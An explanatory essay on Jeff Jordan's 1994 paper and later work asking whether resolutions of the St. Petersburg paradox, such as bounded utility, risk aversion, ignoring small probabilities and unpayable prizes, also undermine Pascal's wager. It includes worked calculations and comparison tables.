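# Jeff Jordan on whether solutions to the St. Petersburg paradox also defeat Pascal's wager

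## The game, the wager and the question Jordan asked

The St. Petersburg paradox is a problem in decision theory, the study of how a reasonable person chooses when the outcome is uncertain. It concerns a gambling game whose average payoff, calculated in the standard way, is infinite, although hardly anyone would pay more than a small sum to play. Pascal's wager is an argument by the French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) that people should bet on God's existence, because the possible reward is infinite and the stake is finite. Both problems rest on the same rule for choosing. In 1994 Jeff Jordan, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, discussed both in a paper called "The St. Petersburg Paradox and Pascal's Wager". Comparing them raises the question of whether a good reason for refusing to pay a fortune to play the game also defeats Pascal's argument.

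### Expected utility and the game

Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The philosophers Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give the example of a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. For someone to whom each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the bet has an expected utility of (1/2 × 10) + (1/2 × −1) = 4.5, and turning it down has an expected utility of 0. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, so this person should take the bet and should be willing to pay up to $4.50 for it.

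Now for the game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2^n dollars.

| Tosses needed | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize | Chance of winning this much or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 | 7/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | $1 | 15/16 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $32 | $1 | 31/32 |
| n | 1/2^n | $2^n | $1 | 1 − 1/2^n |

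Each extra toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every line contributes one dollar. The list never ends, so the game's expected utility, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, is larger than any finite number. We can call this an infinite expectation. The rule that worked for the $10 bet therefore implies that a player should pay any finite fee to play once.

A player who pays $25 loses money unless the first four tosses all come up tails, because the first four prizes are each less than $25. The chance of a loss is 15/16. At a fee of $1,000 it is 511/512, and a player who pays $1 million makes a profit about once in 524,000 games. The philosopher Ian Hacking, quoted in Wikipedia's *St. Petersburg paradox*, wrote that "few of us would pay even $25 to enter such a game."

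The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that this is not strictly a paradox, because nobody has derived a contradiction, but the rule does recommend something that looks absurd. The entry also quotes the decision theorist James Joyce, who found a further oddity. The rule ranks a gamble with infinite expectation above every payoff it could deliver, since each payoff is finite. A gambler who follows the rule would therefore rather hold the unplayed ticket than whatever it turns out to pay.

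Nicolaus Bernoulli posed a clumsier version of the problem in a letter to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort on 9 September 1713. In his version, a player rolls a die until a six appears, for prizes such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 coins. With those prizes, each term in the sum for the expected value is five thirds of the one before, so the total grows even faster than in the coin game. Montmort replied that such problems were not difficult, but he never worked out the sum. Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published the most famous treatment in 1738 in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, which gave the game its name. He thought any fairly sensible person would gladly sell the chance to play for twenty ducats, in a version where the first prize was one ducat.

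### Pascal's bet

Pascal had died half a century before Nicolaus Bernoulli's letter, but he already had the rule that the game makes trouble for. He wrote that a gambler's certain stake should stand to the uncertain gain as the chance of winning stands to the chance of losing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* put this into symbols. If a gamble pays W with probability P and otherwise nothing, and f is the fair stake, then

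f / (W − f) = P / (1 − P), and so f = P × W,

which is the gamble's expected utility. Put an infinite prize in place of W, and no finite stake is too high.

Pascal did put one there. The passage comes from the *Pensées*, a set of notes that he never finished, and it contains at least three separate arguments for betting on God. One of them uses no probabilities at all: it says that the bettor who chooses God does at least as well whatever turns out to be true. The St. Petersburg game has no bearing on that one. What philosophers usually mean by "Pascal's wager" is the argument from expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out with a table like this, where p is the probability that God exists and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are any finite numbers:

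| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ | ∞ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ | finite |

The top row comes to (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁). Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, and adding or subtracting a finite amount doesn't change that, so the total is infinite. The bottom row is a sum of finite amounts, so it is smaller whether p is one half or one in a billion, and however pleasant a life the bettor gives up. The only value of p that stops the argument is zero. Some writers also treat damnation as infinitely bad, but the argument works without that.

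"Wagering" here includes trying to acquire belief as well as deciding to believe, which most people cannot do at will. Pascal advised doubters to take holy water and have masses said, expecting belief to follow.

Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, traced the idea that the wager's reward is infinite to one common picture of heaven, in which life never ends and each moment is as happy as the last. Such an outcome has infinite utility, meaning it is worth more than any finite amount.

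Commentators disagree about whether Pascal meant the argument to cover very small values of p. Golding (1996), reviewing *Gambling on God*, a collection of essays on the wager that Jordan edited, thinks he did not. On Golding's reading, Pascal turned to the stakes only because he held that the evidence for and against God was evenly balanced, and he brought in the infinite reward to answer someone who feared staking too much on an even bet. Pascal's own words give some support to both readings, since he wrote of one chance of gain against any finite number of chances of loss and soon afterwards went back to equal risks. Most later writers have adopted the stronger claim that any positive probability is enough. The difference matters for the comparison with the game because one standard reason for refusing to play is that people may ignore very small chances, which doesn't apply to a chance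 of one half.

### Two ways to reach infinity

Both calculations end in infinity, but it enters them at different points. In the game, every prize is finite. The chance that heads never comes up is zero, so the player goes home with a definite sum, and infinity appears only in the total over all possible outcomes. In the wager, a single cell of the table holds an infinite amount, and a bettor who wins receives all of it. The game involves only a potential infinity, a series that continues past any given point, whereas salvation, as Hájek and Jackson note, is an actual infinity. Aristotle accepted potential infinities but doubted actual ones.

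The St. Petersburg game has an infinite expected payoff because its list of prizes never ends. Removing any one prize, or even the first thousand, leaves the expected payoff infinite. But if the game stops after 100 tosses, with no prize if heads has not appeared by then, the expected payoff drops to $100. Pascal's wager has no endless list of prizes. Its infinite expected value comes from a single infinite payoff, and removing that payoff leaves only finite ones.

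Heaven, as Jordan described it, contains an endless series of happy moments. Those moments all belong to a single outcome, so someone who wins the wager gets every one of them, whereas a St. Petersburg player gets only one of the game's infinitely many possible payoffs.

For the same reason, the game and salvation differ in worth, even though the arithmetic gives ∞ for both. Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs make this point in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the game. They argue that someone who has something worth more than any finite amount of money, such as true love, would be foolish to trade it for a ticket to the game, because the ticket is certain to pay something finite. So the game is worth more than each of its prizes and less than anything of infinite worth.

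The probabilities differ too. In the game, a fair coin fixes them, and they shrink toward zero as the prizes grow. In the wager, the only probability that matters is the bettor's own estimate of how likely it is that God exists. Two people can give very different estimates without either having miscalculated, and a bettor's estimate does not shrink because the reward is large.

A person who distrusts the St. Petersburg game can keep the money and decline to play. Pascal denied that anyone can decline to wager on God: "you must wager. It is not optional." On his view, putting off the decision is wagering against. Golding considers this premise important and complained that none of the essays in Jordan's collection examined it. It is less clear how much the premise adds to the comparison between the game and the wager, since refusing the game is also a choice with a known result, and the expected-utility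 rule compares refusing with playing just as it compares the two rows of Pascal's table. But the premise does rule out shelving the whole calculation on the grounds that infinite sums are too strange to act on.

### The challenge

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Pascal's Wager about God*, Paul Saka objects to the wager by asking why infinite expectation is a reason to believe in God if it is no reason to pay a fortune for the game. He concludes that we might hesitate to rest a religious commitment on decision theory, since the game suggests that the theory is a poor guide when infinite values are involved. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the wager, Hájek likewise lists the paradox among the reasons for doubting that rationality always requires maximising expected utility, and remarks that it is especially apt in this case.

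The wager's defender also can't easily rely on the usual justification for going by expectations, that a gambler's average winnings tend towards the expected amount over many repetitions. Hájek observes in his notes that the strongest mathematical result of this kind assumes a finite expectation. The wager also can't be repeated, as Jordan conceded in 1998 when he called it "in a significant sense, a singular bet". The same goes for a single round of the St. Petersburg game.

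John Byl argued in 1994 that Pascal's wager can work with a finite reward, provided it is high enough, however improbable God may be. Saka replied that the St. Petersburg game can also be made finite. If the game is capped at one million and one tosses, its expected payoff is $1,000,001, yet Saka doubts that anyone would pay a million dollars to play, and he thinks the declining value of extra money is only part of the reason. If he is right, the challenge also applies to wagers with an enormous finite reward.

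Jordan's paper, on pages 207 to 222 of volume 23 of the journal *Philosophia* (PhilArchive, *Results for 'St Petersburg paradox'*), was one of several pieces Jordan published on the wager around that time. A year earlier, *Pascal's Wager and the Problem of Infinite Utilities* (Jordan 1993) addressed a related problem. Once infinite rewards are allowed, almost any act has an infinite expectation, even brushing one's teeth, since there is some chance that it ends in heaven. Jordan proposed adding a second step for choosing among the acts that tie. *Gambling on God*, a collection of nine essays, appeared in the same year as the *Philosophia* paper and includes an essay by Jordan on the objection that Pascal overlooked rival gods. Reviewing Jordan's book *Pascal's Wager* in the journal *Mind*, Duncan (2008) called Jordan "a leading thinker" on the subject.

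Whether refusing the game commits someone to rejecting the wager depends on why they refuse. Philosophers and economists have offered many reasons, which we can call resolutions. One is that extra money matters less the richer a person is, and another is that no casino could pay the larger prizes. A resolution carries over to the wager if, applied consistently, it also defeats the argument from infinite expectation. Someone who wants to turn down the game and still bet on God needs at least one sound resolution that does not carry over, and must find fault with every resolution that does.

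## Testing each resolution on the wager

Commentators disagree about how much the St. Petersburg game damages Pascal's wager. Neugebauer, in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, calls the game a counter-example to the wager. Grumball holds in his doctoral thesis, *Pascal's Wager* (2013), that the wager survives every current objection, including this one. Neither verdict holds for every resolution of the paradox. Jordan's later writings are relevant to several of the tests below. The worked numbers are illustrations, and neither they nor the verdicts drawn from them come from Jordan's 1994 paper.

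### Utility that levels off

Daniel Bernoulli's resolution was diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. He proposed that the utility of money grows as its logarithm, so going from $512 to $1,024 adds only as much utility as going from $2 to $4. The game is then worth exactly $4 to a player with no other wealth. Richer players should pay more, though not much more. Neugebauer reports that when the first prize is one ducat, Bernoulli's formula gives two ducats for someone who owns nothing and about six for someone who owns 1,000.

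None of this affects the wager, because the logarithm converts money into utility and the infinity in Pascal's table is already an amount of utility. A critic could apply the idea to heaven, so that each day there adds less than the last. Jordan describes a heaven where happiness never diminishes like this, but the wager can survive even if the critic is right. Suppose the first day in heaven is worth 1 unit, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The values shrink towards zero, yet their sum still passes every finite number. Eternity has a finite value only if the days lose value quickly enough. For example, if each day is worth 99.9% of the one before, the total is 1,000 units.

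Diminishing marginal utility doesn't resolve the paradox either, because the prizes can be made to grow faster, as the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives the example of prizes of $100, $10,000, $100 million and so on, each the square of the one before. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of the prize, these are worth 2, 4 and 8, and the expected utility is infinite again. Prizes can be chosen to have this effect for any way of valuing money that rises without limit, and Menger concluded that utility must have an upper bound.

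Cramer had suggested a bound in 1728, when he wrote that sums above 2^24 coins, about 17 million, would please him no more than 2^24 coins would. Neugebauer objects that people would still take the larger sum, if only to leave it to their children. That objection is fair against Cramer's version, but a bounded utility can keep rising towards a limit it never reaches, as the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 rises towards 1.

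Suppose each dollar is worth one unit, up to a maximum of 2^20 (1,048,576) units for any outcome. The first twenty possible results of the game still contribute 1 unit each. The later ones together contribute 1 more, because the chance of reaching them is 1/2^20 and each is worth 2^20. So the game is worth 21 units.

If utility is bounded at 2^20 units, heaven can't be worth more than that either, so the wager loses its infinite expectation, though the reward is still enormous. Suppose believing lowers a person's utility by 100 units, heaven has the maximum value, and an unbeliever receives nothing even if God exists. Wagering for God then has an expected utility of (p × 1,048,576) − 100, where p is the probability that God exists. That is positive when p is above about 1 in 10,500. But 100 units is a low estimate of the loss from a lifetime of religious practice, and if the loss were 100,000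 units, p would have to exceed about 1 in 10.

Raising the ceiling affects the two problems very differently:

| Ceiling on utility | Worth of the game | Wager succeeds, at a cost of 100, if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | 21 | about 1 in 10,500 |
| 2^30 | 31 | about 1 in 10.7 million |
| 2^40 | 41 | about 1 in 11 billion |

Each doubling of the ceiling adds only one unit to the price of the game but halves the probability required for the wager to succeed. Someone who thinks heaven is worth a trillion units can therefore still refuse to pay $50 to play. This helps finite wagers, which Jordan later preferred. It also weakens Saka's capped-game argument in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A cap of a million and one tosses allows a prize of more than 2^1,000,000 dollars, and a finite wager can work with a far smaller reward.

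The claim that heavenly happiness doesn't diminish protects the infinite wager, but it also brings back the St. Petersburg paradox. A defender of the wager might say that money has a ceiling and heaven does not, which would justify refusing the game as Nicolaus Bernoulli and Cramer described it. But the prizes could instead be days in heaven, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests. If those days never lose value, a game that pays 2^n of them has an infinite expectation, and the ceiling on money gives no reason against trading any finite good for a ticket. A player who gave up a whole earthly life for one would have an even chance of getting just two days.

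The defender does better to ask why anyone should accept a ceiling on utility. The economist Kenneth Arrow accepted one because the theory needs it to avoid the paradox. Someone who already thinks endless happiness is worth more than any finite amount won't find that persuasive. The older Stanford entry adds that people who are sick of ice cream can still enjoy Mozart, so each good may lose its appeal without limiting the total utility a person can receive.

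### Aversion to risk

Some people refuse the St. Petersburg game because it is risky. Risk aversion here means valuing a gamble less because of the spread of its outcomes, beyond any effect already included in expected utility. The philosopher Paul Weirich proposed in 1984 that a gamble's risk depends on its stakes. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, the game has a finite utility if aversion to risk increases fast enough as the stakes go up. Grumball also reports Weirich's view that enough goods in hand are worth more than any number of goods one only has a chance of getting.

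That maxim also applies to the wager, since a bettor with a good enough earthly life could count it as the birds in the hand and turn down any merely possible reward. The effect of subtracting a penalty for risk is less clear, because the wager has an infinite expectation. Subtracting a finite penalty leaves the expectation infinite, and subtracting an infinite one gives ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

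Pascal's defenders can also use risk aversion to support the wager by including damnation as a possible outcome. If unbelievers may suffer an infinitely bad outcome, the unbeliever is taking the great risk, and a cautious person has a reason to believe similar to the reason for insuring a house.

Risk aversion is a doubtful explanation of the game anyway. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that many people buy lottery tickets, and that more do when the jackpot is unusually big. If larger prizes can make up for risk, someone can redesign the game with larger prizes. If no prize can make up for it, the resolution also conflicts with expected utility in ordinary cases, such as staking $1,000 on a one-in-a-hundred chance of $200,000.

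Lara Buchak's theory of risk, published in 2013, gives exact numbers. Buchak starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. One weighting she discusses squares the chance. In the game, the calculation goes like this:

- The player is certain to get at least 2.
- There is a 1/2 chance of getting at least 4, an improvement of 2. Squaring the chance gives 1/4, so this adds 1/2.
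- There is a 1/4 chance of getting at least 8, an improvement of 4. Squaring the chance gives 1/16, so this adds 1/4.
- The next improvement adds 1/8, and so on.

The total is 2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 3. This seems a sensible price for the game, but the same method doesn't defeat the wager. A bettor who gives God one chance in a thousand now uses a weight of one in a million, and the result is still infinite.

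The paradox returns, however, if the prizes are 4^n instead of 2^n. The player is certain of 4. The 1/2 chance of at least 16, an improvement of 12, adds 12 × (1/2)² = 3. The 1/4 chance of at least 64, an improvement of 48, adds 48 × (1/4)² = 3. Every further step adds another 3, so the total is infinite. Buchak accepts that squaring alone doesn't solve the problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she must also allow people to neglect some very small probabilities.

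The same trouble arises with any weighting that gives every positive chance some positive weight. An infinite reward still gives the wager infinite expected value, and prizes that grow fast enough do the same for the game. A weighting that gives some positive chances no weight would avoid this, but it amounts to ignoring small probabilities. Squaring does make a finite wager harder to defend. With a ceiling of 2^20 and a stake of 100, the bettor needs p to be above about 1 in 102, compared with 1 in 10,500 under the ordinary calculation.

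In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) replaces expected utility with stochastic dominance, a more permissive rule. One option dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a better chance of reaching some level. The rule forbids only dominated options. A person offered $100 or a ticket to the game may take either, because the ticket might pay more than $100 but has only a 1 in 64 chance of doing so.

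Tarsney also applies the rule to a choice between two options that each give a 90% chance of the same finite outcome. The first adds a 9% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell, and the second reverses those two chances. Both expectations are undefined, yet the rule requires the first option, which is surely right. The rule gives Pascal less support when applied to his own table. If belief requires any earthly sacrifice, wagering against God guarantees a level of earthly happiness that wagering for God may not reach, so neither option dominates. The rule then permits unbelief, at least when nothing else in the bettor's life is uncertain. If belief requires no earthly sacrifice, the rule requires belief, but Pascal then doesn't need an infinite reward.

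### Ignoring very small chances

Nicolaus Bernoulli did not think his cousin had solved the problem. He wrote to Cramer in 1728 that a sensible person refuses to pay 20 coins because the chance of winning so much is too small to count, whatever pleasure the money might bring. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold, concluding that people may disregard any chance of 1 in 10,000 or less. He reasoned from mortality tables, which gave odds of 10,189 to 1 against a man of 56 dying within the next day, a risk that a healthy man of that age doesn't worry about.

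The game has a 1 in 8,192 chance of ending on the thirteenth toss and a 1 in 16,384 chance of ending on the fourteenth. Buffon's threshold falls between these probabilities, so only the first thirteen outcomes count and the game is worth $13.

Buffon's resolution affects the wager only if the bettor's probability that God exists is below the threshold. Someone who gives God one chance in a million may treat that chance as zero, which removes the infinite reward from the calculation, but someone who gives God one chance in a hundred still has to count the reward. So the resolution defeats only the stronger claim that any positive probability is enough, and doesn't affect Golding's even-odds reading of Pascal.

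Neugebauer's experiments found thresholds much higher than Buffon's. Among versions of the game that allowed more than six tails in a row, participants offered no more for longer games than for shorter ones. Neugebauer inferred that they were ignoring chances of 1 in 64 or less. Two follow-up studies put the threshold nearer 1 in 16. A threshold that high would cover many more doubters. But these findings are about what people do, and a further argument is needed to show that people are right to ignore such chances.

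Buffon had no principled cutoff below which a chance can be ignored. A man of 56 who ignores a constant daily risk of death for ten years has ignored about a 30% chance of dying in that time. Nicolaus Bernoulli saw no reason to count a chance of 1 in 99 and dismiss a chance of 1 in 100.

What the threshold excludes also depends on how the possibilities are divided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that any particular order of a shuffled deck has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, yet one of those orders is sure to come up. In the St. Petersburg game, each result beyond thirteen tosses falls below Buffon's threshold, but "more than thirteen tosses", taken as a single possibility, has a chance of 1 in 8,192, so it counts, and its expectation is infinite. Likewise, if a bettor gives God one chance in a hundred and splits that equally among a thousand detailed theologies,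 each has a chance of 1 in 100,000 and the threshold removes them all.

Nicholas J. J. Smith gave a better defence in 2014. He argued that no practical rule can demand infinite precision, so for each decision there is some positive threshold below which a person may ignore outcomes. The threshold can differ from case to case, which avoids having to ignore half a million one-in-a-million risks. But the Stanford entry notes that this is only a permission. A person who counts every outcome and pays a fortune for the game has done nothing wrong by Smith's principle. Likewise, an atheist with a low enough p may either refuse or accept Pascal's bet. Bradley Monton defended a stricter view in 2019. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he held that we should discount very small probabilities to zero regardless of the utilities, because people who maximise expected utility can end up needlessly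 poor. That would give people a firm reason to refuse the game, and confirmed atheists a firm reason to refuse the wager.

In 1998 Jordan argued that a person can assign probability zero to a "cooked-up theology" that has nothing in its favour beyond being logically possible, just as Jones can assign zero to the idea that Jones had no parents. He accepted that this exposes the person to a series of bets that is sure to lose money, but thought that only a nearly omniscient bookmaker could take advantage of it. Jordan was arguing that some probabilities are zero, whereas Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities that are known to be positive. Nobody can use Jordan's argument to refuse the St. Petersburg game, because with a fair coin the chance of fourteen tosses is 1 in 16,384, not zero.

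In his 2006 book, Jordan used the same argument to exclude invented gods while keeping those of actual religions. Duncan objected that a god who rewards honest sceptics seems about as probable as the traditional Christian one. If so, it is hard to justify giving the first a probability of zero and the second a positive probability.

### Prizes nobody could pay

Condorcet, as Grumball reports, complained that after a hundred tosses the winner would be owed a mass of gold bigger than the sun. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote in 1983 that anyone who offers the game is "a liar", since no one has an unlimited bank. The limited bank explains fairly well why people will pay only a low price to play. A house that stopped the game after 25 tosses would need $33.6 million for the top prize, and its game would be worth $25. A house with $1.1 trillion could go on to 40 tosses, which would add only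 $15 to the game's value.

The objection doesn't apply to an omnipotent God. Grumball treats God's ability to deliver an infinite good as a precondition of the wager, and says that without it a bettor could legitimately object. A doubter might suspect that God exists but can't or won't deliver it. That doubt lowers p without making it zero.

The defender therefore seems to have a reason to refuse the game that leaves the wager intact. But the same calculation that supports the wager also supports accepting the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson noticed in 2012 that the offer has an infinite expectation if there is any chance at all that the bank can keep its promise. A Pascalian can't easily deny this chance, having already allowed that there may be a God with unlimited resources, who might cover the bank's debts.

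Jordan's view of invented theologies suggests that the bettor could give zero probability to the idea that God underwrites casinos, because there is no evidence for it, and keep a positive probability for heaven. This is consistent, and it is the most promising way to refuse an actual offer of the game while accepting Pascal's argument. But it doesn't resolve the paradox as philosophers usually state it. They ask what the game would be worth if the prizes were certain to be available, and Jeffrey's reply is a reason to think that this will never be certain. Someone who finds it absurd to pay a fortune even with guaranteed prizes still needs another resolution.

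### Results

In the table, the values of the game are in dollars, or in units of utility where a ceiling or weighting applies.

| Resolution | Worth of the game | Effect on the infinite wager | Does it carry over? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 4 | None | No | Faster-growing prizes restore the paradox |
| Bounded utility, ceiling of 2^20 | 21 | Leaves only a finite wager | Yes | Believers can deny that heaven has a ceiling |
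| Weirich's risk aversion | Finite | An earthly life may outweigh any possible reward | Yes, unless damnation is in the table | Larger prizes may make up for the risk |
| Squared probabilities | 3 | None | No | Prizes of 4^n restore the paradox |
| Stochastic dominance | Refusal permitted at any fee above 2 | Unbelief permitted if belief has a cost | Yes, in the simple case | Paying a fortune is also permitted |
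| Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | 13 | Removes the reward if p is at or below the threshold | Only for those bettors | No clear basis for a threshold or for dividing outcomes |
| Unpayable prizes | 25 if play stops after 25 tosses | None, if God is omnipotent | No | Any chance of full payment restores the paradox |

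## Whether decision theory can exclude the game and keep an infinite prize

Pascal's defenders want a theory that lets them turn down the St. Petersburg game and still give salvation an infinite utility. Jordan changed his mind about whether they should try. In 1993 he proposed a way of choosing between infinite expectations. In 1998 he advised Pascal's defenders to stop using infinite expectations, and in 2006 he defended their use again, though he ranked a different wager higher.

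### Breaking ties

The 1993 proposal answers a problem that the philosopher Antony Duff raised in 1986. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. If God exists with probability p, this person's chance of salvation is p/2, and half of an infinite expectation is still infinite. The expected-utility rule therefore ranks tossing the coin equally with wagering outright. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, describes how Hájek extended the problem to people who try their best to avoid belief, because they also have some chance of becoming believers. So all of Pascal's premises could be true without giving anyone a reason to go to mass.

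Jordan answered that one should choose, among acts with infinite expectation, the one most likely to pay off. Wagering outright beats tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, because p is larger than p/2. George Schlesinger proposed much the same principle in 1994. Bartha thinks the verdict is obviously right but that the principle looks ad hoc unless it follows from a general theory of preference.

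Byl's finite reward makes the extra principle unnecessary. If salvation is worth some enormous finite amount U, wagering outright contributes p × U and tossing the coin contributes half as much, so the ordinary rule already favors wagering outright.

Jordan's principle does not apply to the St. Petersburg game, because it covers only cases where both options have infinite expectations. A player deciding whether to pay $1,000 to play is comparing an infinite expectation with a finite one.

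### Jordan's case against infinite utility

By 1998 Jordan had accepted an argument from the philosopher Edward McClennen, a contributor to *Gambling on God*. The argument relies on monotonicity, a standard axiom of decision theory. Under this axiom, if someone prefers one prize to another and two gambles offer only those prizes, they must prefer the gamble with the better chance of the preferred prize.

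Suppose one gamble gives a 0.9 chance of heaven and another gives a 0.1 chance, and both otherwise give an ordinary earthly life. Monotonicity requires preferring the first. But if heaven has infinite utility, both gambles have infinite expected utility, so the expected-utility rule requires indifference between them. Anyone who gives heaven infinite utility must therefore violate either monotonicity or the expected-utility rule.

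Pascalians can't simply drop the axiom, because the rule of maximising expected utility depends on it. The usual justification for the rule is the theorem that, if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expectation. Jordan asked what reason there is to trust the rule without the axioms.

Bartha shows that two other axioms fail. A 50% chance of heaven with $1 as the consolation prize should be better than the same chance with no consolation prize, but both have infinite expected value. And if $1 ranks between heaven and nothing, some gamble between the two should be exactly as good as $1. No such gamble exists, because any positive chance of heaven makes the gamble infinitely valuable and a zero chance makes it worthless.

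Jordan's 1993 principle ranks the options as monotonicity requires, but only by overriding the expected-utility rule, which implies indifference between them. A Pascalian who adopts the principle still needs a reason to trust expected utility when comparing heaven with earthly life.

McClennen's argument also works if the prize is a ticket to the St. Petersburg game. A 0.9 chance of a ticket and a 0.1 chance of one both have infinite expectations, yet the first is plainly better. So the argument gives the same reason to reject the game's infinite expectation as the wager's.

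Jordan considered a solution that Jordan Howard Sobel had suggested. Some number systems contain infinite numbers that behave like ordinary ones, so that 0.9 of an infinite number is larger than 0.1 of it. Jordan was cautious about using them because doing so requires a nonstandard decision theory. He also thought that a grocer should be able to use an argument meant for the general public.

### What a finite wager can do

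Jordan therefore recommended a wager with an enormous but finite reward. This version has a smaller audience:

| View of God's existence | Jordan's name for the person | Infinite wager | Finite wager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1/2 | Parity agnostic | Persuasive | Persuasive |
| No definite probability | Indeterminate agnostic | Persuasive | Persuasive |
| Between 0 and 1/2 | Convinced atheist | Persuasive | Persuasive to the upper third and some of the middle third |
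| Probability of 0 | Nonsensical atheist | No force | No force |

Jordan's placement of the limit is hard to justify. If the thirds refer to the range of probabilities, the bottom third lies below 1/6. Suppose, as before, that believing means giving up 100 units and that an unbeliever receives nothing if God exists. A wager that fails just below 1/6 would then have a reward of only 600 units, which is not enormous. Jordan himself noted that a larger reward allows a smaller probability.

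Rival theologies are a better reason for a limit. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober considered a theology on which atheists go to heaven and believers are punished. With equal finite rewards, belief has the higher expected value only if Pascal's theology is more probable than the rival. Someone who gives Pascal's God one chance in a thousand might well give the rival one in five hundred, and raising both rewards equally wouldn't make belief the better choice. Jordan replied that a god who rewards people contrary to our ordinary sense of fairness is untrustworthy, so the rival's promised reward should carry little weight.

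He saw other advantages in the finite wager. If rewards are infinite, any invented theology with some chance of being true is as attractive as Pascal's, whereas finite rewards leave only a manageable number of competitors. A finite reward also suits believers who think of heaven as timeless, since an endless series of happy moments requires time.

### The capped game

Saka's capped game, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a good test of this retreat because its expectation is just over $1 million and nothing in it is infinite. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, a person who satisfies all the standard axioms can still be required to pay a million dollars to play.

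The first thousand tosses account for only $1,000 of the expectation. The other 99.9% comes from longer games, and the chance of one is about 1 in 10^301. Making the expectation finite therefore doesn't remove the absurd advice. Someone who refuses the capped game needs another reason, such as a low ceiling on utility or a threshold below which chances are ignored.

Neither reason does much to weaken a finite wager addressed to agnostics, who give God a substantial probability. Byl's version is more vulnerable because it is meant to offset any probability, however small, with a large enough reward, which is also how the capped game reaches its million-dollar expectation.

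### The earthly benefits of belief

In his 2006 book, as Duncan describes it, Jordan answers critics of infinite utility and again recommends the act most likely to win the infinite prize. But he prefers a "Jamesian wager", named after the philosopher William James, which relies on the benefits that belief brings in this life. He supports it with what he calls the Next Best Thing rule, under which one should choose an option if its best outcome is at least as good as any rival's best, its worst is at least as good as any rival's worst, and it does better in every other case.

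| | A god who saves believers | A god who saves only unbelievers | No god |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | Salvation | No salvation | Happier life |
| Do not believe | No salvation | Salvation | Less happy life |

The best outcomes are equal and so are the worst, so the choice depends on the last column. The rule doesn't multiply utilities by probabilities, so the size of salvation's utility doesn't matter. It also doesn't favor either playing or refusing the St. Petersburg game at a fee of $25, because playing has a better best outcome but a worse worst outcome. So a person can consistently refuse the game and accept this wager.

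The drawback is that the wager now depends on disputed facts. Jordan accepts that it works only if the evidence for and against God is evenly matched, and cites studies in which believers are happier and healthier. Duncan replies that some scientists have challenged this research, and that happiness based on a false belief may be worth less. He adds that religion might do society more harm than good, and that this possibility belongs in the table too. According to an article in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, Saka notes that in some studies belief is associated with greater well-being for individuals but lower well-being for societies.

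### Measuring everything against heaven

Bartha thinks Jordan gave up infinite rewards too soon. His alternative compares two outcomes relative to a base outcome that is no better than either, instead of assigning heaven a number. Heaven is infinitely good relative to a comfortable life if a person prefers any chance of heaven, however small, to the comfortable life, even if failing to get heaven means getting the base outcome. Because this definition uses only preferences between gambles, it doesn't require multiplying by infinity.

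The rule is then to maximise expected utility relative to the best outcome. In Pascal's table, salvation is the best outcome and scores 1, while every earthly outcome scores 0 because it is negligible by comparison. Wagering for God has an expected score of p, tossing a coin to decide scores p/2, and wagering against God scores 0. A 0.9 chance of heaven now beats a 0.1 chance. If several gods offer the same reward, the bettor should choose the most probable one. Bartha keeps all the standard axioms except the one that requires some gamble between heaven and nothing to be exactly as good as $1.

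This answers Duff and McClennen, but it makes Pascal's argument less persuasive. Pascal tried to show that people should prefer any chance of heaven to any earthly good. Bartha's method assumes that preference, and he concedes that the argument won't persuade people who lack it.

The method does not exclude the St. Petersburg game either. Bartha proves his rule only for decisions with finitely many acts and possible states of the world, but the game has infinitely many possible results and no best prize to measure the others against. When no outcome is infinitely better than another, his rule gives the same answers as the ordinary one, so under his rule a player who values each dollar equally should still pay a million dollars for Saka's capped game.

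### Ruling out endless doubling

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) comes closest to what the Pascalian wants, which is to exclude the St. Petersburg game and keep an infinite prize. It argues that the preferences behind the paradox are irrational, but for reasons other than infinite utility.

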